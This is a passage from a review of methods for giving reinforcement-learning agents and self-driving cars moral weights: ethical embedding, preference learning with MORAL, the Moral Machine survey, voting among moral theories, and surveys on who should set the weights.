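Li and Okhrin gave their three risk terms equal weights, and the driving teams that Knox and colleagues questioned had found theirs by trial and error. Two lines of research try to avoid choosing weights by hand. In one, the designer only ranks the objectives by importance, and an algorithm calculates weights that enforce the ranking. In the other, people demonstrate or compare behaviour, and an algorithm estimates the weights that best fit what they did or preferred. People still make a moral choice in both, but they express it as a ranking, demonstrations or comparisons instead of numbers.

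### The smallest weight that makes harm unprofitable

If the weight on ethics is too low, a machine breaks a moral rule whenever doing so earns enough reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* finds that some existing methods do not rule this out. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) use a method they call ethical embedding to calculate how high the weight has to be.

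The machine receives a task score and an ethics score. The ethics score drops by 1 point for each broken norm and rises by up to 1 point for a praiseworthy action. A policy counts as ethical if it never breaks a norm and also earns as much praise as any policy could. Among the ethical policies, the best is the one with the highest task score. The method looks for the smallest weight w at which no other policy can match it on

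task score + w × ethics score

Suppose the ethical policy scores 5 on the task and 0 on ethics, and the only alternative scores 8 on the task and −2 on ethics. If w is the weight on the ethics score, the ethical policy has the higher total when 5 > 8 − 2w, so w must exceed 1.5. At a weight of 1, the ethical policy totals 5 and the alternative totals 6, so the machine does the harm. Raising the weight to 1.6 lowers the alternative's total to 4.8, so the machine follows the ethical policy instead.

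With more policies, the algorithm first finds all those that are best for some weight. As the weight on ethics rises, each of these becomes the best in turn, from the lowest ethics score to the highest. The last one before the ethical policy therefore has the second-highest ethics score, and the algorithm only has to find the weight at which these two policies tie.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate this on a game in which a walker finds rubbish blocking the way to work. The walker can throw it aside, possibly hitting someone, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer.

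| Policy | Task score | Ethics score | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Never hits the other person | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

They set the weight at 7.1, and a standard learning algorithm settled on the bin within 1,500 practice runs.

A weight calculated this way depends on how much the machine would gain by causing the harm, so it doesn't measure how bad the harm is. In the example with scores of 5 and 8, raising the harmful policy's task score to 11 would double the required weight to 3, although the harm is the same. Cutting the harm from 2 points to 0.02 would raise the required weight from 1.5 to 150, because a much smaller number of harm points would have to offset the same gain.

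The weight also guarantees only which policy ranks first, not how the others rank. This is how ethical embedding avoids Skalse and Abate's proof about priority orderings. At a weight of 1.6, a harmless policy that scores only 4 on the task totals 4, less than the harmful policy's 4.8. So a machine that hasn't yet found the best harmless policy may still score higher by doing harm.

### Several values in order

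Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extended the method to a ranked list of values. The machine's task becomes one of these values, called achievement, and may not be ranked first. The ethical policy is now the one that a strict priority ordering would pick. The researchers prove that, in any environment with finitely many situations and actions, some set of positive weights makes that policy the best.

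The example is a self-driving car on a small grid, with safety ranked above comfort and comfort above achievement. Two pedestrians walk around the grid and choose at random which crossing to use. The car moves zero, one or two squares at a time. It gets 14 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 for every other step. It also loses 10 points on safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 on comfort for driving over a bumpy square. A policy that maximizes only achievement scores 10 on it but incurs large penalties on safety and comfort. The ethical policy scores 6 on achievement and incurs no safety or comfort penalties.

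The algorithm returned weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.55. If they follow the order in which the paper lists the rewards, which is achievement, comfort, safety, then comfort has a higher weight than safety, although safety ranks first. (The paper swaps safety and comfort in places, so the two weights may be the other way round.)

The published method cannot prevent this. With the weight on achievement fixed at 1, it considers the weights that make the ethical policy best and chooses those that give that policy the lowest total score. But the ethical policy has no safety or comfort penalties here, so its total is 6 whatever the other two weights are. All the pairs it considers are therefore tied, including those that put safety far above comfort.

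On the original grid the difference is harmless, because the car can avoid both pedestrians and bumps. Suppose roadworks then force it to choose between them. With comfort weighted at 0.75 and safety at 0.55, the car loses 7.5 points for driving over a bump and 5.5 for hitting a pedestrian, so it hits the pedestrian. If the weights are swapped, it loses 7.5 points for hitting a pedestrian, which is still only about half of what it gains by arriving. Recalculating the weights for the new layout would restore the ranking, but a real car encounters new layouts all day.

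Recalculating is also slow. On artificial grids with seven positions per dimension, the algorithm took about 6 seconds for four values, 12 minutes for six and nearly five hours for seven. Each added value also added a dimension, so the last grid had about 820,000 possible situations. A car that measures positions and speeds continuously has infinitely many. Almost all the time goes into finding the policies that are each best for some choice of weights. If people later change the ranking, the algorithm can reuse those policies and find new weights in a fraction of a second.

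### When every option harms someone

The 2022 guarantee assumes that at least one policy breaks no norms and earns the most praise possible. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) states a similar condition for its own method, that a sufficient weight exists if at least one ethical policy exists. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set true moral dilemmas aside, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that if there are good arguments for every option, a machine that picks the wrong one does no more harm than a human would.

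That may be a fair reply for a rare emergency. But even on an ordinary drive, whether a harmless policy exists depends on how the designer words the norm. If the norm forbids exposing anyone to any risk, the only harmless policy is to stay parked, and a weight may not be able to enforce even that. Suppose the task score equals the car's speed v and its risk equals v². The total v − w·v² is highest at v = 1/(2w), which is above zero for every weight, however large, so the car still moves. The published proofs avoid this problem by assuming a finite number of situations and actions.

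A norm that sets a ceiling on each person's risk works better. In the truck example, the designer could deduct a point for any manoeuvre that puts somebody's risk above 7. Swerving halfway then gets an ethics score of 0 and the other two manoeuvres get −1, so a large enough weight on the ethics score makes the car swerve halfway. No weights on the two risk scores could do that. The embedding calculates the weight, but the designer still has to choose the ceiling.

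If the ceiling is too low for any manoeuvre to meet, the method can choose whom to endanger by how much time each manoeuvre saves. Suppose one norm protects the pedestrian and another the passenger, each with a ceiling of 5. Swerving towards the truck breaks one norm, holding the lane breaks the other, and swerving halfway breaks both. The first two tie at −1, and the task score breaks the tie in favour of the faster one.

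The 2023 version still gives an answer here if the ranking treats the pedestrian's safety and the passenger's safety as separate values. If the pedestrian ranks first and the passenger's risk has a weight of 1, the car swerves whenever the pedestrian's weight exceeds 1. Even a weight of 1.01, which looks like nearly equal concern for both people, has the same effect in this encounter as absolute priority for the pedestrian. If holding the lane gave the pedestrian a risk of 1.01 instead of 9, the weight would have to exceed 800 for the car to swerve. A single set of weights that enforced the ranking in both encounters would therefore need a pedestrian weight above 800.

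Moral duties can also conflict within one ethics score. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes a delivery robot on a bridge while someone is drowning. If the robot hurries to help, it may push another person into the water. A plausible reward gives 1 point for rescuing everyone and takes 1 away for pushing someone in, so the two cancel out. Raising the weight on ethics multiplies both numbers equally, so they still cancel out. The thesis argues that morality may require the rescue despite the danger, and proposes teaching the robot which moral reasons override others.

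When some violations are unavoidable, their distribution matters as well as their average. Singh and colleagues set a budget of one violation per game in their survival experiment and compared training methods at similar average game scores. In the worst tenth of games, policies trained on a weighted sum averaged 2.20 violations. Policies trained with a limit on average violations, enforced by an adjustable multiplier, averaged 1.14, and those trained with a rule that judged each game separately averaged 1.04. The methods were indistinguishable on average return and average violations alone. The embedding also produces a weighted sum, so it offers no protection against a few very bad drives when some violations are unavoidable.

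### Inferring weights from demonstrations and questions

Multi-objective methods can find the efficient trade-offs, but as *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out, they do not determine which one to deploy. A designer who has no ranking to start from can try to infer the trade-off from what people do.

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assumed that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever the person is trying to achieve. Their learner loses points for actions that people almost never take in the same situation, and gains points for actions that people nearly always take but that it would otherwise neglect. In one test, a car overtakes slower traffic while injured cats, standing in for injured people, lie in some of the lanes. The researchers generated the "human" data from random movements that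 mostly followed ethical rules, rather than collecting it from people.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that copying people reproduces their habits, which may not be ethical. If most drivers pass parked cars too fast, a car trained this way learns to do the same.

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) combines demonstrations with questions. The method first learns a separate reward function from each demonstrator. It trains one program to imitate the demonstrator and another to tell the imitation from the original, which produces a reward function that scores the demonstrator's behaviour highly. To find weights for combining these reward functions, the method starts with a wide range of possible weights, all equally likely, and trains a policy on their average. From time to time, a person is shown two recent runs and chooses the better one. The method then makes the weights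 that fit this answer more likely, recalculates the average and continues training.

To interpret an answer, MORAL uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

A run's score here is its weighted sum. People usually choose the run with the higher score, and they do so more reliably when the gap between the two scores is wider.

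Suppose the pedestrian's weight in the truck example is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, and a person prefers swerving towards the truck to holding the lane. If the weight is 0.4, the weighted risks are 5.8 for swerving and 4.2 for holding, and the formula gives that answer a probability of 17 per cent. If the weight is 0.6, the two risks are swapped and the probability is 83 per cent. This one answer therefore raises the probability that the weight is 0.6 from 50 to 83 per cent. To ask fewer questions, MORAL looks for pairs of runs for which either answer would rule out many weights.

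This procedure has the same limits as the weighted sum. Suppose somebody wants the danger shared and prefers swerving halfway to both swerving fully and holding the lane. No weight makes swerving halfway score best, so at least one of her two answers has to count as a mistake under the model. Even at the best-fitting weight, 0.5, the probability of the pair of answers is only about 7 per cent. If she keeps answering consistently, the resulting estimate is that she weights both people equally and makes a lot of errors. A car trained on that estimate would swerve fully or hold its lane, but never swerve halfway as she wanted.

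Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two grid worlds, neither of which involved driving. In one, the machine had to lead six people out of danger and spend time putting out a fire. After 25 questions, MORAL rescued 5.76 people on average and scored 40 for firefighting. A method that learned only from comparisons, without demonstrations or the built-in score for firefighting, rescued about as many people after 1,000 questions but scored only 12 for firefighting.

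The other test was a delivery task with people to help, tiles to clean and vases to avoid. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, but both avoided the vases. When the researchers used only those two learned rewards and answered every question in favour of the run that broke more vases, the trained machine still broke fewer vases as training went on, because reweighting two rewards that both discourage breaking vases cannot produce a reward that encourages it. This protection depends on the demonstrations, so if both demonstrators had driven too close to cyclists, no answers could have taught a car to leave more room.

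In MORAL's tests, other programs supplied all the demonstrations, and fixed rules generated all the answers to the questions. When the researchers made one answer in ten random, the policies strayed noticeably further from the intended preferences. Singh and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to answers their own rule produced, and they say this distils a stated ethic instead of learning one from behaviour. MORAL's tests likewise show that the method can recover a preference somebody has already written down, but not how well it works with people who hesitate, misread a scene or change their minds.

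*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* asks people which of two runs they prefer overall and which does better on each value. For self-driving cars, this would distinguish people who disagree about what is safe from people who agree on what is safe but care less about safety. The method assumes that members of a society nearly agree on what their values mean. Its tests also use synthetic environments.

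### Two raters and 200 crashes

Mbrice and colleagues asked real people about crashes. They described each of their 200 scenarios with 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each of three directions. Each scenario ends after the car makes a single decision. Two students without training in ethics chose the more ethical manoeuvre from pairs. The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on these choices, and it supplied most of the policy's reward.

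The researchers labelled the casualty-minimising manoeuvre in each scenario as correct, and the policy chose it in 17 of the 40 test scenarios, or 42.5 per cent. When they removed the human feedback and trained directly on the environment's reward, agreement with the labels peaked at 90.3 per cent. They conclude that the raters rewarded inaction and self-sacrifice, and that the policy accurately learned these preferences. In support, Mbrice and colleagues cite the long-standing psychological finding that people judge harm done by acting more harshly than the same harm done by not acting.

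The comparison suggests that the problem lies in the feedback stage, since the same kind of policy could learn the casualty rule without it. But the two percentages are not strictly comparable. The 90.3 per cent score doesn't correspond to a whole number of scenarios in the test set (40), the training set (160) or the full set (200), so it may be a running average from training. The other percentage is based on so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 58 per cent.

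The pattern of errors also fits the explanation poorly. The policy trained on human feedback never swerved left, although that was the correct choice in half of the scenarios, so its agreement could not exceed 50 per cent. A preference for inaction would explain why it often held its lane, but not why it swerved right and never left. A reward model that had learned a bad score for "left" from too few comparisons would explain both. According to one of the paper's captions, the reward model overfitted to "human preference noise", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the policy learned what the raters valued.

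Another reason to doubt the self-sacrifice explanation is that the labels count only pedestrian casualties, so a manoeuvre that injures the passengers to spare pedestrians is already labelled correct. A rater who favours self-sacrifice should therefore often agree with the labels. A rater who also counts passengers might disagree with the labels while still trying to minimise total casualties. Counting how often the two students chose the labelled manoeuvre would help test the explanation, but the paper reports only what the policy chose.

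Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that with so few raters, the reward model may pick up the quirks of individual raters. The experiment is still a useful warning that a policy trained on human judgements can end up ignoring the most common right answer, and that its designers can mistake this for a moral insight.

### Preferences and values

Even a perfect record of people's preferences might be the wrong guide for a car. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues treat moral values as facts about what is good or bad, which makes them more than preferences over actions. They argue that some norms must hold without exception and cannot be learned from observing people alone. For example, a shopping robot should never decide to steal, no matter how many people it has seen do so.

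Even someone who rejects that view of morality can doubt the answers. People may approve of a rule in general but resist it when it applies to themselves or their families. Mbrice and colleagues cite a well-known survey that found this pattern for self-driving cars. If a pedestrian and a buyer would answer differently, the learned weight depends on which of them the researchers ask. A person comparing two animations also faces none of the danger that her answers distribute.

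Paired comparisons also have a technical weakness, because they record how consistently people prefer one outcome to another, not how much worse the other is. Suppose 95 per cent of people prefer a scrape to a broken leg, and 95 per cent prefer a broken leg to death. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these two comparisons puts a broken leg midway between a scrape and death. A car that maximises the average score would then treat a certain broken leg as equivalent to a coin toss between a scrape and death, which hardly anyone would accept. Asking people to compare risks instead of certain outcomes would supply the missing information, which a driving policy needs because it is almost never certain in advance who will be hurt.

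A stated ranking avoids this error, but someone still has to choose the ranking. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues separate the ethical problem of deciding what to encode from the technical problem of encoding it, and say they address only the second. Peschl and colleagues say that technical methods alone cannot determine which values a machine should have. In MORAL, a single person still settles the final trade-off, even after the system has learned from several demonstrators.

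The two routes can be combined. In 2017, Arnold and colleagues proposed that a machine should learn a reward from people while obeying explicitly stated norms. In a car, people's answers might set the balance between comfort and delay, while a separate rule caps the risk to any one person. With a cap of 7 in the truck example, the car would swerve halfway even if every rater preferred holding the lane.

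## What can be done when people or moral theories disagree?

A reward learned from raters reduces everyone's answers to a single set of weights, and a cap on risk applies one rule to everybody, so neither shows that people disagree. Surveys have measured how much people disagree about what a car should do in a crash, and some researchers have built learning agents that use several moral theories to make each decision.

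### The Moral Machine

The largest survey is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions collected from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma shows a self-driving car with failed brakes. One group of characters dies if the car stays on course and another dies if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Across the 13 dilemmas in a session, the site varies nine factors: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether sparing them requires a swerve.

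Several factors change at once, so a single answer doesn't show why a visitor gave it. Awad and colleagues therefore compared how often characters with a given attribute survived with how often characters without it did, averaged over everything else. For age, the difference was 0.49, so visitors spared the younger group about three times in four. The preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were also strong. The researchers considered the preference for pedestrians over passengers too weak to be of much use in policy debates.

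They also sorted 130 countries into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America and France. The weak preference for pedestrians was about the same in all three. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally. A planner that reduces the weight of risks to rule-breakers by a fixed amount, like the one by Geisslinger and colleagues, would therefore match public opinion better in some countries than in others.

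The visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. Every outcome also involved certain death for one group, whereas a driving policy mostly chooses between small probabilities of injury. A weak average preference can mean either that hardly anyone cares or that two groups hold strong opposing views that cancel out.

### What people mean by equal treatment

The main criticism of the method is that it forces a choice. A visitor who thinks the car should ignore sex cannot say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put similar questions to about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Those who had to favour one group answered much as the Moral Machine's visitors had. Others could also choose equal treatment, and most did. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but when equal treatment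 was an option, 97.9 per cent chose it.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. When Bigman and Gray reworded the third option in a second study, support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex, fitness and status, but 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

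The reply also reported data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each factor after their session, with the midpoint meaning no preference. The midpoint was the most common answer for pedestrians versus passengers. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, so users with a weak preference started near the middle, but the pattern was similar among those who had moved the slider. Equal treatment was also the most common answer to this question in Bigman and Gray's first study. The two teams therefore disagree much more about age than about pedestrians and passengers.

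Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics don't influence the choice. An impartial car still needs a further rule for choosing where to steer. The researchers gave 102 people dilemmas about age, gender and social status, and worded the impartial option in three ways. Participants chose it 76 per cent of the time when it meant staying on course, 67 per cent when it meant choosing at random, and 61 per cent when it meant alternating between the two victims. In the dilemmas about age, however, only 41 per cent chose the impartial option.

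In the truck example, these readings of equality lead to different manoeuvres. Staying on course means holding the lane, choosing at random means tossing a coin to decide whether to swerve, and dividing the danger evenly means swerving halfway. A survey showing that most people favour equal treatment doesn't show which of these they want. Paulo and colleagues did not ask about pedestrians and passengers, and people may like staying on course less when it protects the passenger but endangers the pedestrian.

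### Answers that depend on time and perspective

People's answers also change with the way researchers ask. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, ran seven studies in the United States and Denmark with dilemmas adapted from the Moral Machine. In the simplest, the car had to kill either one pedestrian or its one passenger. Of the participants told to answer within five seconds, 21.5 per cent sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5 per cent of those who had thirty seconds. (The researchers excluded about a quarter of the participants for answering too slowly or too quickly for their group, which could have affected the comparison.)

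Participants who imagined being the pedestrian sacrificed the pedestrian 22.8 per cent of the time, and those who imagined being the passenger did so 32.4 per cent of the time. Every group mostly spared the pedestrian, so perspective changed only the strength of that preference. A second study reversed the default, so that the car would kill the passenger unless it swerved, and found no significant difference. People were therefore probably not just expressing a preference for swerving.

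*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021) also found that people tend to protect whoever they imagine being. Support for sacrificing the passenger grew with the number of pedestrians it would save, but participants who imagined being the passenger remained more reluctant than the others, even when the number of pedestrians was largest.

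### Giving each theory a share of the decision

A designer can also start from the moral theories that people disagree about. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman give each theory a credence, which is the probability that the theory is right. Every action in every situation gets a score under each theory, and the learner is trained to find a compromise. A credence differs from a weight on an objective because it applies to a whole theory, which already settles how to treat both the pedestrian and the passenger. For example, pedestrian risk is an objective, while "choose the lowest total risk" is a theory.

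One compromise is to multiply each theory's scores by its credence and add them up, which works only if the scores are on the same scale. In the truck example, the total-risk theory scores each manoeuvre as minus the sum of the two risks, and the worst-off theory scores it as minus the higher of the two.

| Scores | Swerve | Halfway | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-risk theory | −10 | −12 | −10 |
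| Worst-off theory | −9 | −6 | −9 |
| Raw average, equal credence | −9.5 | −9 | −9.5 |
| Same, with total-risk scores times ten | −54.5 | −63 | −54.5 |
| Total-risk theory, standardised | 0.71 | −1.41 | 0.71 |
| Worst-off theory, standardised | −0.71 | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Standardised average, equal credence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the theories get equal credence, the raw average of their scores favours swerving halfway. Multiplying the total-risk theory's scores by ten moves swerving halfway to last place, even though what that theory recommends and how it ranks gambles stay the same. Ecoffet and Lehman show the same effect in a simulated trolley problem, where the agent made different choices after they multiplied a deontological theory's scores by ten. Deontological theories judge actions by rules, and under this one, only harm that the agent itself causes is wrong.

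Variance voting removes this dependence by putting each theory's scores on a standard scale:

vote for a = C₁ × (Q₁(a) − μ₁)/σ₁ + C₂ × (Q₂(a) − μ₂)/σ₂ + …

C is a theory's credence, and Q(a) is the expected score under that theory for action a and everything that follows. μ is the average of the theory's scores over the available actions, and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. For the total-risk theory, μ is −10.67 and σ is 0.94, so swerving gets (−10 + 10.67)/0.94, or 0.71. Multiplying all the theory's scores by ten multiplies both the numerator and σ by ten, so the result stays the same.

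At equal credence, all three manoeuvres tie. Swerving halfway ranks first when the worst-off theory has more than half the credence. When it has less than half, swerving fully and holding the lane tie for first, because both theories rate endangering the pedestrian and endangering the passenger as equally bad.

This calculation treats the encounter as the only one. In training, σ² is the average variance over all the situations the policy meets, so a theory has more influence in situations where, by its standards, more is at stake than usual. The car's response to one encounter therefore depends on the other situations in its training. A car trained mostly on motorways could respond differently to the same pedestrian than one trained in towns, even with identical theories and credences.

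Once the standard deviations settle, variance voting is a weighted sum of the theories' scores, so it has the weaknesses of a weighted sum. It can choose to swerve halfway here because the worst-off theory already ranks that manoeuvre first. If instead one theory counted only the pedestrian's risk and the other only the passenger's, their scores would have the same spread, so standardising would change nothing and the car would not swerve halfway at any credence.

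### Budgets, compromises and irrelevant options

Ecoffet and Lehman also tested Nash voting, which trains a separate learner for each theory. Each learner gets the same budget of votes for a drive and can spend it for or against any action. The system multiplies each learner's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can do better by changing only its own strategy.

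In a single decision, each learner has a reason to spend its whole voting budget on its favourite action, even if it prefers that action only slightly. The theory with the higher credence then wins, whatever the stakes. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, the learners sometimes saved votes for the second, and the stakes began to affect the outcome.

Nash voting can also miss an obvious compromise. In one test, the agent could let a trolley hit several people, divert it towards two others, or push a large man in front of it. Pushing the man scored best under the utilitarian theory, which counted everyone harmed. Under the deontological theory, pushing him scored −4, diverting the trolley −1 and doing nothing 0. With Nash voting, the agent only pushed the man or did nothing, apart from minor artefacts. With variance voting, it chose the compromise of diverting the trolley when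 its credences in the two theories were close.

With either method, a theory's score has to reflect what the agent will do next. In another test, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. When the utilitarian scores were calculated as if the push would follow, the agent often lied, and then the other theory blocked the push. The equivalent in a car would be pulling out to overtake a cyclist and then abandoning the pass. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by calculating every theory's expected score under the compromise policy.

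A different weakness of variance voting is that an option no theory favours can change the result. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that both theories scored far below the others, the agent never took it, but in many cases stopped diverting the trolley and did nothing. The new action widened the spread of the utilitarian scores and so weakened the utilitarian vote on the other actions. Removing such actions beforehand works in that example, but not if some theory with a tiny credence favours them.

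The same thing happens in the truck example if the list includes a fourth manoeuvre with a risk of 9 for both people. The total-risk theory's standard deviation rises from 0.94 to about 3.3, while the worst-off theory's falls slightly. Swerving halfway now wins once the worst-off theory has about 21 per cent of the credence, instead of 50. If a planner generates many candidate paths, its designers would therefore have to be careful about how many bad ones it includes. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow limits how far they can improve on this. Ecoffet and Lehman explain that a voting rule that doesn't involve chance cannot both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless one voter dictates the result.

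If the car picked a theory at random for each decision, in proportion to the credences, it would follow a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent in about 1,000 of every million decisions, however extreme that theory's recommendations.

All of these experiments used small grids, with one training run for each version. Nash voting was often unstable, and for unstable runs the researchers chose the plot they judged best represented the equilibrium.

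### A test with jaywalkers and animals

*Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) extends Ecoffet and Lehman's code with two scenes modelled on the Moral Machine. In one, the agent can divert a trolley from a group crossing legally to a jaywalker, and in the other, from a group of people to an animal. Despite the title, both scenes still use a trolley on a two-dimensional grid, with no passengers to weigh against pedestrians.

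They added a theory of justice to utilitarianism and deontology. It ignores age, gender and social status and looks mainly at whether people are crossing legally. The reward combines "action harms", which depend on what the agent does, such as diverting the trolley onto somebody, pushing the large man or lying, with "dimensional harms", which depend on who gets hurt. Under the justice theory, diverting the trolley onto any victim loses 1 point, plus another if the victim is human and another if the victim was crossing legally. Taken at face value, these scores make hitting a law-abiding pedestrian three times as bad as hitting an animal and one and a half times as bad as hitting a jaywalker. Variance voting would not correct these ratios, because it changes only the overall scale of a theory's scores.

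In the animal scene, Nash voting reduced harm to people, but its choices did not change with the number of people on the track. Variance voting's choices did, under the utilitarian and justice theories. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that variance voting "outperforms" Nash voting, based on plots of the harms at different credences and group sizes. They report no numerical score and don't compare either method with human judgements or a plain weighted sum. The result mostly confirms, in new scenes, Nash voting's insensitivity to stakes, which Ecoffet and Lehman had already found, and doesn't support the paper's broader claim that the approach brings cars closer to human values.

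### Credences, missing theories and prohibitions

Ecoffet and Lehman assume the credences come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. A survey measures how popular a theory is, not how likely it is to be right. The Moral Machine can't supply credences directly either, because it measures preferences about factors such as age and the number of lives at stake, and several theories could explain the same answers. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" approach that combines lay people's intuitions with expert judgement, but the designer would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

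The result also depends on which theories are included. Suppose the designers give 60 per cent credence to the total-risk theory, 39 per cent to the worst-off theory, and 1 per cent to a theory that forbids steering danger towards anyone who was not already facing it. Without the third theory, swerving and holding the lane would tie for first place, so adding it breaks the tie in favour of holding the lane. The pedestrian then bears a risk of 9 because of a theory that the car's designers consider almost certainly wrong.

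Designers must also decide which theories are comparable. Ecoffet and Lehman recommend adding the raw scores of comparable theories first and standardising only the rest. The total-risk and worst-off theories both use risk points, so a designer could argue that they need no standardising. Swerving halfway would then need only 40 per cent credence in the worst-off theory instead of 50. But sharing a unit doesn't prove that a point matters equally under both theories, and no calculation can settle whether it does.

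Theories that forbid actions outright fit this framework least well. Suppose the theory against redirecting danger scores both swerving and swerving halfway at −10, and holding the lane at 0. After standardising, holding the lane scores 1.41 and the other two score −0.71. A penalty of 10 million would give the same figures. If this theory has 20 per cent credence and the worst-off theory has 80 per cent, the car swerves halfway, even though the first theory forbids it. If the first theory's scores were left unstandardised, a huge penalty would rule out both swerves even at 1 per cent credence.

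Ecoffet and Lehman mention the Borda count for theories that only rank actions. It gives each action points according to its place in the ranking. These points can enter the vote, but a prohibition becomes a low ranking that other theories can outvote. They suggest priority orderings as another starting point for such theories, though a strict ordering would again let the theory override the others regardless of its credence.

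## Who is entitled to set the weights?

Somebody has to supply the numbers, whether a car follows a weighted sum, a ranking or a vote among moral theories. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) lists three groups who could decide: the consumers who buy the cars, the manufacturers who program them, and the governments that may regulate what manufacturers offer. In the published designs, the researchers who write the reward function decide by default. Pedestrians and cyclists bear much of the risk, but they can influence the decision only as voters.

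### Approving of a car and buying it

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of US residents in 2015, with 1,928 participants in total. In the first survey, 76 per cent of the 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also placed the most moral way to program a car on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85.

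Approval of sacrificing the passenger depended heavily on how many pedestrians it would save. In the second survey (451 people), only 23 per cent approved when it would save a single pedestrian. Frank and colleagues later found that most participants spared the pedestrian when the choice was between one pedestrian and one passenger. The survey results therefore conflict on which person most people would protect, which is the choice the pedestrian and passenger weights have to settle.

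The third survey (259 people) asked participants to imagine riding with somebody else, such as a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on average, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice its passengers was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them. In the fourth survey (267 people), participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy.

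Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person is tempted to ride in a car that protects its passengers while everyone else's car minimises casualties. Governments often solve such dilemmas by regulation, so the last two surveys asked about it. Among 376 people, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when it would save ten lives. Among 393 others, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. The researchers warn that regulation could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents, by delaying a safer technology.

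A mandatory setting could increase road deaths by putting off even a small share of buyers, as some invented figures show. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 90 of every 100 road deaths without a mandatory setting and 91 with one, and the benefit is proportional to their share of traffic. If half of all traffic would be self-driving without the mandate, the cars would prevent 45 of every 100 deaths. With the mandate, their share would have to be at least 49.5 per cent to prevent as many. The mandate would therefore increase deaths if it put off more than about one buyer in 90.

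The surveys are weak evidence of how many buyers it would put off, though. The participants were not buying anything, and Bonnefon and colleagues caution that attitudes to such a new issue may change. Like the Moral Machine's dilemmas, the scenarios also involved certain death instead of small risks. In the experiment from *Considering Perspectives*, counting everybody's risk raised the car's own risk by less than 9 per cent. If a self-driving car is ten times as safe as a human driver, its passengers would still face, even with that increase, less than 11 per cent of the risk they face with a human driver, and buyers who understood this might not mind.

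In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) told 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan that driverless cars would prevent over 90 per cent of accidents, then surveyed them. People in both countries were less willing to buy a car with a mandatory setting than one that let them choose. Most British participants wanted a car that saved the most lives or protected their family, while the Japanese preferred to save pedestrians. A government that imposed one setting to suit the British would therefore go against Japanese buyers' preferences, and not all of those buyers would have chosen selfishly. Both samples were volunteers from online work platforms, so the difference between the countries may be smaller or larger than the survey suggests.

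### The ethical knob

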